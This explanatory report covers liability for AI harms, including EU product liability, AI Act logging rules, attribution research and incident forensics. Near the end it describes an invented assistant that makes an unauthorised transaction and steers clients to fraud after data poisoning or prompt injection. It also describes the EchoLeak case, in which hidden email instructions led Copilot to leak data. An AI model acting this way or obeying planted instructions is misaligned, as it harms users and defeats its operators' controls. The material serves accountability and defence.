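A presumption of causation matters most when the evidence is incomplete. In countries such as Germany, a judge must normally be firmly convinced of a fact before accepting it. Under that rule, Ben loses if the judge is only 60 per cent sure that the advice injured him. With the presumption, the company loses, because it has not convinced the judge that the advice didn't injure him. The company therefore has a good reason to keep logs that might clear it, such as those showing that Ben had already taken the medicines when he asked his question.

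Even after full disclosure, Ben may be unable to explain how the network went wrong. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if he meets two conditions. He must face excessive difficulties in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity, and he must show that what he cannot fully prove is at least likely.

Better attribution tools could weaken this protection. If causal tracing became cheap and reliable, a court might decide that claimants no longer faced excessive difficulties. Ben would then need an expert with access to the model's internals to trace the answer. The three-year period for bringing a claim could also start sooner, because it runs from when Ben knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company that could be liable.

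However, the tools would help him in another way. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and better methods for finding faults make that harder to prove. It cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale if it still controlled the software. If Matthias's self-adjusting lift had injured a passenger, its maker could therefore be liable even if nobody had foreseen what the lift would learn.

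Stage attribution could decide which company finally pays. A fine-tuner that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control counts as a manufacturer, but it is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its changes did not affect. When several companies are liable, Ben can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then pursue the others. A distributor can also become liable if there is no identifiable manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Distributors therefore have a reason to know where their products come from.

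Ana might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a company's fault and a system's output. It would also have covered types of loss that the product rules leave out. Without it, she depends on national law and on whatever records the bank has kept.

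### Who must keep logs, and from when

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (Springlex, 2024) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that help companies monitor the system in use.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, and banks must keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, according to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor.

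None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as Ana's loan assistant, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the start date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installed a loan assistant today and never significantly changed its design might never have to keep logs under the Act.

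Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the product liability directive, Ben could usually bring a claim up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, as long as he also met the three-year limit. If he used the chatbot in January and his doctors connected his illness with its advice in September, the pharmacy might have deleted the log in July, even if the chatbot counted as high-risk. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a court could decide that medical advice needed longer, but the log would already have been deleted.

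Even a complete log may not show who dropped the bank's review step or what they knew about the risk. To find that out, Ana would need emails and meeting minutes, which the logging rules do not cover.

### What companies gain by keeping less

The directive requires a defendant to disclose the evidence it has, so on a literal reading a company could avoid handing over a damaging record by never creating it. Ben could instead rely on a separate presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the legally required means of logging its operation. But until the AI Act's duties begin, Ben would need to find such a requirement in another law.

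Privacy gives companies a legitimate reason to record less data. Under what Flux Point Studios calls the conservative reading of the Act, companies should log only what the Act's stated purposes require and use pseudonyms where possible. This protects users but can also remove details an investigator would later need.

In American federal courts, a party that anticipates a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If records are lost because it failed to take those steps, and they cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to order measures that make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions, such as ruling against the party or telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

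A company that routinely deletes chats after 30 days, before anyone has complained, will therefore often escape these sanctions. But a court can order a company to stop deleting them. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be relevant to a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

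Confidential settlements can keep the cause of a harm secret even after someone has found it. Suppose the chatbot has injured 40 people, each of whom could claim $50,000. The company could pay Ben $150,000 for his silence, three times what he lost, and still spend much less than the $2 million it might owe if his case alerted the other 39. Those people may then never learn that they have a claim. The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but not settlements.

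Contracts can then limit how much the party identified by tracing has to pay. If the fine-tuner has paid $400,000 to injured users and stage attribution proves that the developer caused all the injuries, a contract that caps the developer's liability at $20,000 leaves the fine-tuner with the other $380,000. The European Union directive prevents companies from using such terms against injured people, but they can still use contracts to divide many of these costs among themselves.

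Insurers have commercial reasons to demand better records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that neither mention nor price it, and that insurers are beginning to exclude it. The paper recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A company that wanted its insurer to pay would then have to keep the records needed for the report.

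Insurance can also give a policyholder a reason to avoid finding the cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider excluding losses from failures of upstream model providers, at least while such losses remain uninsurable. Three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so a single fault could lead to many claims at once. With this exclusion, the pharmacy's insurer would pay if the pharmacy's own settings caused Ben's injury, but not if the underlying model did. The insurer might therefore be willing to pay for causal tracing, while the pharmacy would have reason to hope that the tracing found nothing.

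### Responsibility by layer

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (October 2026) proposes dividing responsibility across five layers of an AI system's history: the choice of what the system should optimise, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and supervision after release. People make deliberate choices at every layer. Courts would divide the damages according to how specifically each party's choices aimed at the harmful output, whether those choices caused the harm, and how foreseeable the harm was.

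The article compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Although the developer did not choose the number that came up, it chose the die, so a court could ask whether the developer should have made a safer one or warned people about the rare dangerous numbers.

Because Ben could rarely prove which design choice led to the answer he received, the article favours presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. For harms with many contributors, the article suggests drawing on American rules for cleaning up polluted sites. As it describes them, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Another model is the vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on every dose.

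One objection to the presumption is that it could be very broad. Wrong medical advice is a foreseeable harm for almost any general chatbot, and if the company cannot explain its model either, it may be unable to rebut the presumption. The rule would then come close to strict liability. That may be acceptable for a large developer, since paying for unexplained harms would encourage it to find their causes.

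The presumption is harder to justify for a small fine-tuner that rents its model. It may have neither the model's internals nor the original training data, so it could lose a case because another company holds the records. A developer with good records could clear itself and leave the fine-tuner liable, even if the developer had been better able to prevent the harm. To avoid this, the law would also have to give the fine-tuner access to the developer's evidence.

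Grading responsibility by how specific each party's intention was could also count against users, since Ben's question was more specific than anything the developer decided. The article's solution is to consider whether the user's instructions dominated the harmful output and whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. Ben got around none, and an ordinary question about two medicines hardly dominates the output.

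Ana's loan officer might fare worse. The article gives users and operators a continuing duty to check what a system produces, and the bank's login record shows that the officer accepted the refusal after four seconds. To defend themselves, the officer would need evidence of how many files the bank expected them to process per hour.

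## Laboratory tests of tracing an output to model parts, training data and training stages

Ben could win a negligence claim if an expert proved that the fine-tuner's unchecked drug leaflets led the chatbot to approve his two medicines. Researchers test whether such proof is possible by changing a model or its training data and comparing the result with a tracing method's prediction. The best methods are now very accurate for small changes to short training runs but much less accurate for long runs. Most published tests use models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots.

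### Restoring one part of a computation

Causal tracing starts from an answer that the model already gives, such as "Salzburg" after the prompt "Mozart was born in the city of". A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes three runs, shown here with invented probabilities:

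1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt unchanged and saves every hidden state. The model gives "Salzburg" a probability of 0.80.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Mozart". The probability of "Salzburg" falls to 0.10.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher keeps the noise but resets one hidden state, say the one for "Mozart" at layer 15, to its value from the clean run. The probability rises to 0.55.

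The noise lowered the probability by 0.70, and restoring one state recovered 0.45 of that, or about 64 per cent. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other state. A model with 40 layers and a prompt of seven tokens has 280 states to test, which takes little time on a modern computer. The states that recover the most probability seem to carry the information about Mozart's birthplace.

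These percentages overlap, so the figures for all 280 states can add up to far more than 100 and aren't shares of a total. Restoring the state at layer 16, for example, might bring back 60 per cent because that state already contains much of what layer 15 passed on.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They found that the decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. To confirm this, they rewrote facts by editing the model's parameters in various places, and the edits worked best in the places they had identified by tracing. Causal tracing therefore seemed to show where a model stores a fact, and so where to correct it.

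Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that it did not hold. The layer where tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. So an investigator who found the component behind Ana's refusal couldn't assume that changing that component was the best repair, and would have even less reason to assume that whoever trained it last was best placed to prevent the harm.

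### From single states to circuits

Causal tracing shows where a computation passes through the model, while circuit tracing tries to reconstruct its steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a more readable component to imitate parts of an 18-layer language model, then substituted it for those parts to make a "replacement model". They drew graphs of how the replacement model's internal features led to an answer. For Ana, a graph like this might show that a feature representing her postcode pushed the assistant towards refusal, which would be more useful to a court than a layer number.

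But the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the model that refused Ana. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains two ways of handling the difference. A full replacement model uses the approximation throughout, so its answer can differ from the original's. A local replacement model corrects the approximation's errors for the prompt in question, which preserves the original outputs but leaves the corrections unexplained. If the decision to refuse Ana depended mostly on those corrections, the graph would miss most of the reason for it.

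In 2025 the method's developers reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Researchers can move on to another prompt when a graph makes no sense, but someone investigating a harm has to explain the prompt that caused it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that the imitation may be unnecessary. They found that they could describe a computation as sparsely with the model's own neurons as with learned features, although researchers had assumed that neurons were too tangled to interpret directly. They then built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. An expert using it would at least be describing the actual model, so the other side could no longer object that the graph explained an imitation.

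### Estimating what one training example did

Data attribution estimates what a model would have done if a training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers use a shortcut called an influence function. If z is the training example and q is the test case, removing z changes the model's loss on q by approximately

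(1/n) × ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

The terms are:

- n is the number of training examples.
- θ\* is the set of parameters the model ended up with after training.
- L(q, θ\*) is the loss on q, a number that is higher when the model's prediction is worse.
- ∇L(q, θ\*) is the test-loss gradient, which gives the rate at which that loss changes as each parameter changes.
- ∇L(z, θ\*) is the same gradient for the training example, and measures how hard z pulled on each parameter.
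- H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ\*. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of z into the distance the parameters would move if z were gone.

For example, suppose a lender uses a one-parameter model that predicts every borrower will pay 20 days late, the average of its 100 past records. One record was entered as 70 days because of a typing error. A new borrower then pays 15 days late. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss on this borrower is ½ × 5² = 12.5. The test-loss gradient is 20 − 15 = 5, the faulty record's gradient is 20 − 70 = −50, and the Hessian is 1. The formula gives (1/100) × 5 × 1 × (−50) = −2.5, so removing the record should reduce the loss by 2.5. Removing it actually lowers the average to about 19.5 days and reduces the loss by 2.4.

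The estimate is good because this loss is bowl-shaped and the average sits exactly at the bottom. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains why neural networks are harder. Their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula work again but change what it measures. The Hessian of a model with two billion parameters would also have four billion billion entries, far too many to compute in full, so every practical method approximates it.

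### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining without the named examples as the ground truth, but calls it intractable in most practical settings. Researchers therefore check their methods on models small enough to retrain many times. They remove a random 1 per cent of the training examples, retrain, and record the loss on a test case. They repeat this with dozens of different random removals, then compare the order of the actual losses with the order the method predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders match exactly, and 0 means the method did no better than chance.

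Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. Their method, MAGIC, achieved a correlation of 0.97 on this model, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC works backwards through every update of the training run to calculate exactly how the final loss would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each example, without approximating the Hessian.

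MAGIC also addresses a question closer to the one a court would ask. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees its data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Older methods predict what would happen on average over many such runs. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random choices fixed and predict what would have happened to one specific model, such as the one that refused Ana.

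The 0.97 figure measures how well MAGIC ranks the effects of removing random bundles of examples. It does not mean there is a 97 per cent chance that a record identified by MAGIC caused Ana's refusal. MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the bundles grow from 1 per cent of the data towards 20 per cent. If Ana's data supplier provided a fifth of the loan records, MAGIC would predict the effect of removing all of that supplier's records less accurately than the effect of removing a small bundle.

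Tracing is also limited by computation, because tracing each output takes three to five times as much as training the model did. If 1,000 applicants complained about the same loan assistant, tracing every refusal separately would take as much computation as training the assistant 3,000 to 5,000 times. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by combining many outputs in a single backward pass and then estimating the separate results. On a language model with 92 million parameters, each of the paper's two methods outperformed the alternatives at the task it was designed for.

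The length of the training run matters even more. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the whole run. For a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 updates, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth produced usable scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 updates in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

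A fine-tuning run like the one behind the loan assistant may be short enough for this method, but the developer's original training run is much longer. An expert might therefore have strong evidence about the fine-tuner's data and almost none about the developer's, even if the developer's data contributed more to the harm.

Lee and colleagues also repeated their training with different random seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. Rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated from one run to another (between −0.01 and 0.09), but patterns for whole types of data were similar across runs. In a separate test, the model solved none of 200 problems after the researchers deleted all the worked examples from part of the training. It solved 148 when they instead deleted the same amount of data at random.

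### Finding the right documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how to identify the document behind a model's answer, which is a different task from predicting losses. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on facts they had made up. Since the facts existed nowhere else, the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught the model each one.

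TRAK, an established tracing method, recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10 per cent when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 per cent to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. If these results carry over to Ben's chatbot, an error repeated in 50 drug leaflets would be harder to trace than an error in one, even though the fine-tuner would have had 50 chances to notice it.

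The main cause was fixable. Only a few tokens in each document carried the evidence, and the usual methods averaged them with all the others. The standard loss also multiplies each token's gradient by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the gradient of the token it learned the fact from is multiplied by just 0.01. Yu and colleagues removed that factor and scored each document only by its strongest tokens. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

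Part of the improvement carried over to a separate test with real facts. After the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its factual accuracy dropped by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent before they changed the loss. The improved version of EK-FAC produced the largest drop, 46 per cent. Better methods like these could reverse an expert's conclusion about the same model within a year. Yu and colleagues advise caution about using current methods in real-world settings.

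Their test involved fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining are harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that supported a given fact. They looked only at facts that the first model had learned and the second had not. Of the ten sentences that each tracing method ranked as most influential, at most 35 per cent mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. They also cite earlier work on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which supporting documents ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

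Many of the other top-ranked sentences were only loosely relevant. In one test on Wikipedia text, 66 per cent mentioned only one half of the fact. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France may well help a model learn where Paris is. But this kind of influence is a poor basis for blame, because the sentence may be true and its author may have done nothing wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

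Their experiment also raises a doubt about but-for causation. The Wikipedia model gave the right answer for 20.5 per cent of the facts that its training text supported. Removing the supporting sentences lowered that by only 3.2 percentage points. The filters may have missed some paraphrases, and a model can produce some right answers from related facts. Still, for most of the facts the model got right, the obvious sentences weren't but-for causes of the right answer. A supplier of false sentences could likewise argue that they weren't but-for causes of a wrong answer.

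*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of changing the data. The near-perfect results for MAGIC apply to a narrower task than most investigators would face.

### Skipping a stage of training

Stage attribution compares the model as trained with the model as it would have been without one training stage. To do this without retraining, Zhang and colleagues record every update during training. They then estimate how each update in the stage affected the final model through all the later updates, and add up the effects.

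To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages. They then started from the version saved just before a stage, skipped that stage, and reran the later ones. The figures below are correlations between the estimated and actual effects across test cases.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
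| Detecting toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Finding enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The X-ray test resembles a supply chain because its three training stages used images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. If a different company had run each stage, the method would have given useful evidence about all three companies, though weaker evidence about the third.

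Another experiment came closer to a discrimination case. A model that detects toxic comments can learn to associate toxicity with words such as "Christian". The researchers divided the model's training into ten stages and estimated which ones had increased its reliance on religious words. The model relied on those words less when they retrained it without the three worst stages, and more when they left out the two stages that had weakened the association.

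The method works less well when a fault is spread thinly. In a test on image recognition, the researchers planted poisoned examples that taught the model to give a chosen wrong label. They could clearly identify the poisoned batches when each batch was either clean or poisoned, but the contrast between batches faded when every batch contained a few poisoned examples. Clerical errors scattered through all of a supplier's loan records would be more like the second case, and data attribution would be better suited to tracing them.

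Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong an estimate can be. In simplified notation, the error is at most

(C × D² / 2) × e^(2ηΛT)

where D is the total size of the updates in the stage, T is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, η is the maximum learning rate (which controls the size of each update), Λ measures how unstable the training is, and C collects the remaining terms. Doubling D makes the limit four times as large. Time matters much more. If 2ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 2.7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end, and about 22,000 for one that began 10,000 updates before the end.

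This is a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. In the X-ray test, the earliest stage did better than the last. But the guarantee is generally weakest for early stages, usually the developer's pretraining, and strongest for late ones, usually someone else's fine-tuning.

The method also needs records that few companies would keep without a reason, including the gradients and the state of the optimizer during training. Saving them made one efficient form of fine-tuning take 10 to 20 per cent longer, and full training of some small image models take three to six times as long. The largest language model in these timing tests had 410 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues describe production-scale models as an open challenge. If a company kept only occasional saved versions of its model, an investigator would have to approximate the missing records.

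### When a harm needs two stages

Suppose the developer's pretraining data contained web pages that falsely claimed Ben's two medicines are safe together, and the fine-tuner then taught the model to answer medical questions directly instead of sending people to a pharmacist. With both the false pages and the fine-tuning, the chatbot gives the dangerous answer with probability 0.90. It gives the right answer if the false pages are left out, and tells Ben to ask a pharmacist if only the fine-tuning is left out.

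Removing either the false pages or the fine-tuning lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0, so each has an effect of 0.90 and is a but-for cause of the whole harm. The two effects add up to 1.80, twice the total harm. Any method that adds up separate effects, as first-order estimates do, would predict that removing both causes lowers the probability by 1.80, which is impossible.

A court that wanted to divide the damages would need another rule, such as the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Each contributor's share is the average change it makes when the contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order. Here, whichever of the false pages and the fine-tuning is added first changes nothing, and the second adds 0.90. Each therefore gets an average of 0.45, and the shares add up to the total of 0.90.

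Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to training data in 2019 under the name Data Shapley, which *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes as a way to guarantee theoretical fairness. Fairness here means that the shares follow mathematical rules, such as equal shares for contributors with interchangeable effects. The experiment shows that the developer's and the fine-tuner's contributions were both necessary. It doesn't show that the two are equally responsible, because the equal split is a convention added afterwards.

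Other conventions would divide the 0.90 differently. The false pages came first, so a rule that followed the actual order would assign all of it to the fine-tuner. A rule based on who could have taken the cheapest precaution might assign it all to the developer. The Shapley value itself depends on how the contributions are counted. If the developer had also run a later training stage that was equally necessary, there would be three contributions of 0.30 each. The developer's share would rise from 0.45 to 0.60, and the fine-tuner's would fall to 0.30. Each company's expert would therefore have a reason to draw the boundaries between contributions differently.

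The opposite problem arises when either contribution is enough by itself, perhaps because the fine-tuner's leaflets repeated the same false claim.

| What was present | Dangerous answer if both are needed | Dangerous answer if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the developer's contribution | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only the fine-tuner's contribution | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

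In the right-hand column, removing one contribution changes nothing, so stage attribution gives both companies an effect of zero. Each could defend itself with an accurate test. The Shapley value again gives them 0.45 each, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would give them 1/2 each. An investigator would notice the problem only by testing what happens when both contributions are removed, and no company has a reason to run that test for Ben.

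### What each method could show a court

Stage attribution gives the most direct evidence about which company was involved, because different companies usually run different stages. Data attribution can identify a supplier, but only if the fine-tuner tracked the source of each record. Causal tracing helps less, since the developer and the fine-tuner may have adjusted the same parameters. An expert could run the same trace on the developer's original model. If the same component already made the dangerous answer more likely in that model, the fine-tuner would have a better defence. All of this assumes that investigators can get the model's weights and training data.

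The evidence would still be uneven. MAGIC works best on short training runs, and the guarantee for stage attribution is strongest for late stages, so both make harms easier to trace to the fine-tuner than to the developer. Suppose the fine-tuner caused 30 per cent of a chatbot's dangerous answers and the developer caused the rest. A court that accepted only reliable evidence might hold the fine-tuner liable for its share and nobody liable for the developer's. That would shift accountability for some of the harm. If the court treated the fine-tuner as the cause of all the harm because no other cause had been proved, blame for the developer's share would move to the smaller, more easily traced company.

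Identifying the choice that caused the harm is harder. Skipping a stage is a drastic change, while the question in negligence law is what would have happened if the company had acted carefully. Suppose a careful fine-tuner would have added examples of warnings, and these would have lowered the probability of the dangerous answer only from 0.90 to 0.80. The effect of the carelessness is then 0.10, much smaller than the stage's effect of 0.90. An expert would have to retrain the model with the missing warnings to measure the effect of the carelessness.

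Experts could also disagree about the methods themselves. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given a negative result. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating their scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", and add that companies could disclose only favourable results.

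For a small fine-tuned model, retraining could settle many of these disputes. Suppose experts use data attribution to narrow 200,000 documents down to 40 suspect leaflets. They then train the chatbot 20 times with the leaflets and 20 times without them, using different random seeds. If 18 of the versions trained with the leaflets give the dangerous answer, and only 2 of those trained without them do, it hardly matters which attribution method to trust. Repeating a large developer's pretraining 40 times would not be feasible.

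Foreseeability depends on what a company knew or could have found out before the harm. A trace run three years later proves that a fault existed, but not that anyone could have found it at the time with the tools and budget they had. The results from Lee and colleagues suggest how courts might separate foreseeable harms from unforeseeable ones. If the influence of a particular leaflet changes completely with the random seed, the fine-tuner could hardly have predicted that this leaflet would lead to Ben's injury. But the influence of a whole type of data was repeatable, so a trial run could have shown a fine-tuner that its model depended heavily on drug leaflets and that it needed to check whether the leaflets were up to date.

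## Tests and tools for reconstructing an incident from records

Retraining a model can settle some disputes, but most people who investigate an AI harm never get access to the model's weights or training data. They start from records of what the system did. Records matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account, because the fault may lie in any of a hundred steps.

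### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI agent to refill a prescription. The software around the model builds a prompt from the customer's request, the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents it has looked up, such as a drug leaflet. The model may write out its reasoning before it calls a tool, for instance to check the stock. The software adds the tool's reply to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete. A full record would include all of this, along with the time, the account and the exact version of the model.

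Much of the evidence disappears within seconds unless someone has arranged to save it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. They adapted the ranking from a rule for investigating ordinary computers, which is to collect the most short-lived evidence first.

| Order of loss | Evidence | Chance of recovering it |
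|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's intermediate calculations, in the chip's memory | Almost none, unless engineers prepared for it |
| 2 | The full prompt, including retrieved documents | Good only if the company logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Good only if someone was capturing traffic |
| 4 | The working memory of the host computer | Possible in principle, but the tools are poor |
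| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Good if logging was on |
| 6 | The store of documents the agent can look up | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | The agent's saved memory and record of tool calls | Good if the software kept them |
| 8 | The model's weights | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | The training data and its history | Good, but usually only for the developer |

The evidence at the bottom lasts longest and can often explain the most about where a fault came from, but the injured person and the deployer usually can't get it. The deployer can save much of the evidence higher up, but only if it decides to before anything goes wrong. If Ana's bank logged its assistant's answers without the prompts, it could prove that the assistant recommended refusal but not which version of her file the assistant had read.

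### One fraud, three investigations

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can read customers' histories, look up documents and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer customers towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted the document store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read (prompt injection). A model update or weak controls on the transaction tool could also be the cause.

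The model's provider has "white-box" access to the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. The provider uses data attribution to link the bad advice to poisoned fine-tuning examples, and has high confidence in the result.

The firm has "grey-box" access, meaning it can examine the prompts, logs, documents and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. It finds that a suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. This medium-confidence finding seems to point away from the firm.

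A regulator with "black-box" access has only the assistant's inputs and outputs. It builds a substitute model that imitates the assistant and uses it to show that the harmful advice was systematic. The regulator cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the text the model had processed, and it learns that the provider has since updated the model, so its confidence is low.

Nobody has tested this framework on a set of real investigations, and the confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own judgements. A "high" confidence level is plausible for the provider because data attribution works best on short fine-tuning runs, but the two advise treating such methods as indicators of a cause, not automatic proof. The provider is also a suspect, and if its update had caused the fraud, the firm and the regulator would have had little way to check whether the provider had reported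 everything it found.

If the firm's policy checks ran as configured, as it found, and the unauthorised transaction still went through, then the configuration allowed it. The firm could perhaps have required a person to approve large transactions. That might make it what Calabresi calls the cheapest cost avoider, even if the provider's proof of poisoning were perfect.

### Why a replay can mislead

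Investigators can try to reproduce an incident by replaying the prompt, but they may get a different answer, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 5 per cent of conversations. An investigator who replays a client's prompt 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing the recommendation. With 100 replays, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

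More replays don't help if the provider has silently updated the model, and Ben's experts could face this problem too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. They note that the EU AI Act's logging rules point towards such a link but don't define one.

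Exact copies can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points. The environment's tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They restored each snapshot five times, with the same random seed as the original run.

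The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had not recorded how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so the copies restarted the sequence from the beginning. When the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, every difference disappeared.

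An expert who reproduced an incident five times with the same result might convince a court, even though all five copies could be wrong in the same way. Checking only the final outcomes would not have exposed the problem, because they matched in every condition. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a replay to measure and report how closely it matches an unaltered original. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers.

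### What companies should keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three kinds:

- System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training data, its system prompt and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as a vague request, a malicious web page or a tool with more permissions than the task needs.
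- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

They apply this scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. The software around the model failed to filter the instructions, which is a system factor. The email's presence in an inbox that Copilot could read is a contextual factor. Copilot either mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised that they were not and followed them anyway. Public information was not enough to determine which error occurred, and the two might need different fixes.

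To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts, the model's reasoning text and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers and deployers to store the complete inputs and outputs of every component by default, with timestamps and version identifiers. They also ask companies to keep a change log for each model version and record each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, they want companies to give investigators a secure way to rerun the same version.

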